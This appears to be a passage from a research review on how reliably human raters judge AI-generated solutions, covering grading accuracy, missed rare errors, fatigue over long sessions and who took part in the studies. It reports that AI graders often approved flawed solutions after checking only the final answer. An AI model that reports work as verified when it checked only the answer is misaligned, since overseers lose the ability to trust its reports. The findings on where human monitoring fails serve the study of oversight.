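People may read in much the same way whether they are judging an argument or learning from it. In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) asked experts and novices to read one proof to understand it and another to judge whether it was valid. Their eye movements hardly differed between the two tasks. Good readers may check as they go, in which case findings about comprehension would be more useful for rating than they appear. Or telling people to check may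 not be enough to change how they read. We can't tell from eye movements alone which explanation is right, because they don't show what a reader concludes from a line.

### Grading compared with solving

School arithmetic takes far less expertise than a university proof, and most adults can both solve a problem and grade someone else's solution. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) asked 195 US adults to each solve three problems and grade nine solutions to other problems on a scale from 0 to 3. A grade counted as correct if a sound solution got a 3 or a flawed one got less than 3.

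| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Solving a problem | 80.8% |
| Grading a sound solution | 83.1% |
| Grading a solution with a wrong answer | 80.3% |
| Grading a solution with a right answer but flawed reasoning | 74.5% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that people are only about 6 points worse at grading solutions than at solving problems, even when a flawed solution reaches the right answer. People also took less time to grade a solution than to solve a problem.

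That comparison makes grading look easier than it is. A coin toss would correctly judge whether a solution was flawed half the time, but a random guess almost never solves an arithmetic problem. It is fairer to compare how often people gave full marks to sound solutions (83 per cent) and to those with hidden flaws (about 25 per cent), which gives a d' of about 1.6. They could tell the two apart fairly well, but still missed about a quarter of the flaws in arithmetic that most of them could do themselves.

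The raters did worst, scoring close to chance, on solutions from which the researchers had deleted a necessary step. Like the students reading proofs, they may not have asked what connected one line to the next. A rater who only has to judge the answer would be right to accept these solutions, but one who is checking whether a model's reasoning supports its answer would be wrong to accept them.

AI graders had more trouble than people with this kind of flaw. GPT-5 caught only 51.6 per cent of the flawed solutions with right answers, and the best of the nine models tested, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4 per cent. All nine could solve nearly all the problems, but they often worked out the answer themselves and then approved the solution because its answer matched. An AI assistant that tells a rater a solution is correct may have checked only the answer.

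These results come from problems with short, definite checks. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) argues that checking takes less effort than doing the work only where such a check exists. For a research-level argument or an unfamiliar problem, the checker must be nearly as competent as the person who produced the work. The difference between the students and the mathematicians fits this view, since the students had every line of the proofs and still could not tell which ones failed.

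### Rare errors and long sessions

In many of the experiments on format, at least a third of the answers were wrong, but a rater who monitors a good model may see hundreds of sound outputs for every bad one. Airport staff who search X-ray images for weapons also look for rare targets, and psychologists have studied this situation with visual search tasks. When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them, an effect called the low-prevalence effect. They give up the search sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. Their ability to tell targets from harmless objects changes much less.

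Suppose a rater accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones when half the answers are right, which is a d' of about 1.7. Suppose also that d' stays the same as errors become rarer, and that the rater always chooses the threshold that gives the most correct verdicts.

| Wrong answers in the set | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
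| 20% | 49% | 5% |
| 5% | 82% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 97% | Under 0.1% |

In the last row, the rater is right 99 per cent of the time but catches only 3 per cent of the errors. Real people probably don't adjust this much, but they adjust in the same direction. A better display that raised d' to 2.2 would help only a little, increasing the share of errors caught in the last row to about 16 per cent. Changing the rewards could do more. If the penalty for missing an error were 99 times the penalty for a false alarm, the best threshold in the last row would be the same as in the first, and the rater would again catch 80 per cent of the errors.

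Another option is to plant known errors among the real items and tell raters when they miss one. This makes errors less rare and gives raters feedback they otherwise lack. Airport screening systems similarly add images of fictional weapons to images of real bags. The planted errors have to resemble the model's own, or raters will learn to catch only the planted kind. AISI still considers the problem unsolved and asks for trials of ways to reduce it.

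Long sessions can also reduce raters' attention. In experiments on sustained attention, people who watch for an occasional signal, such as a clock hand that jumps further than usual, tend to detect fewer signals as time passes, often within the first half hour. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. Its size may differ for raters, whose work may be less monotonous because they have to read and judge every item.

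Someone who rates for a full shift may skim a display that a fresh participant reads carefully, but the experiments on format can hardly measure this. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study judged ten solutions in roughly ten minutes. Jain and colleagues let people work for up to three hours in some waves, but analysed only the first 28 or 42 ratings from each person. That made fast and slow raters easier to compare, but it also removed many of the ratings that would show tiredness.

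### Who took part in the experiments

Raters include crowd raters, who do short online tasks with little preparation; trained raters, who regularly do one kind of task; and domain experts, such as doctors or mathematicians. The table shows what we can learn about each type of rater from the main groups of participants.

| Who took part | Studies | Crowd raters | Trained raters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
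| University students | Zhou and colleagues (125 people), Lim and colleagues (50, recruited in class), Nguyen and colleagues (63), Zhu and colleagues (19) | A rough guide, though students may be better at mathematics | How people start out, before practice | Very little, because most problems were far below expert level |
| School leavers | Palod and colleagues (125) | A good guide to items that raters can't solve themselves | A little, when the model knows more than the rater | Almost nothing |
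| Online workers | Vasconcelos and colleagues (731), Si and colleagues (80), Jain and colleagues (475 in the first wave) | The closest match | How people start out, before practice | Almost nothing |
| Online workers with more practice | Jain and colleagues (about 471 per group in the later wave) | What may change as they gain experience | The best guide of these groups | A hint that assistance may stop helping |
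| People with analytical jobs | Friedman and colleagues (24) | Little | Some guide to careful, well-paid work | Little, because the questions needed no special knowledge |

Everyone in Zhou and colleagues' experiment had taken at least one mathematics course beyond high school, but the problems were for schoolchildren, so the results apply best to raters looking for slips in work they could have done themselves. Lim and colleagues accepted any adult who was comfortable reading English, so their group probably varied more, although they recruited through announcements in university classes. School leavers facing entrance-exam problems are closer to the case that worries AISI, in which the model knows more than the people judging it.

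The largest gap in the evidence concerns domain experts, whom developers already depend on to judge the hardest outputs. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), four AI systems attempted ten research problems in mathematics and produced 39 solutions that needed grading. Two or three independent referees checked each solution, and for seven of the ten problems, at least one solution passed with minor revisions or none. A clearer format could save such referees a lot of work, but none of the studies in the table tested formats on people like them.
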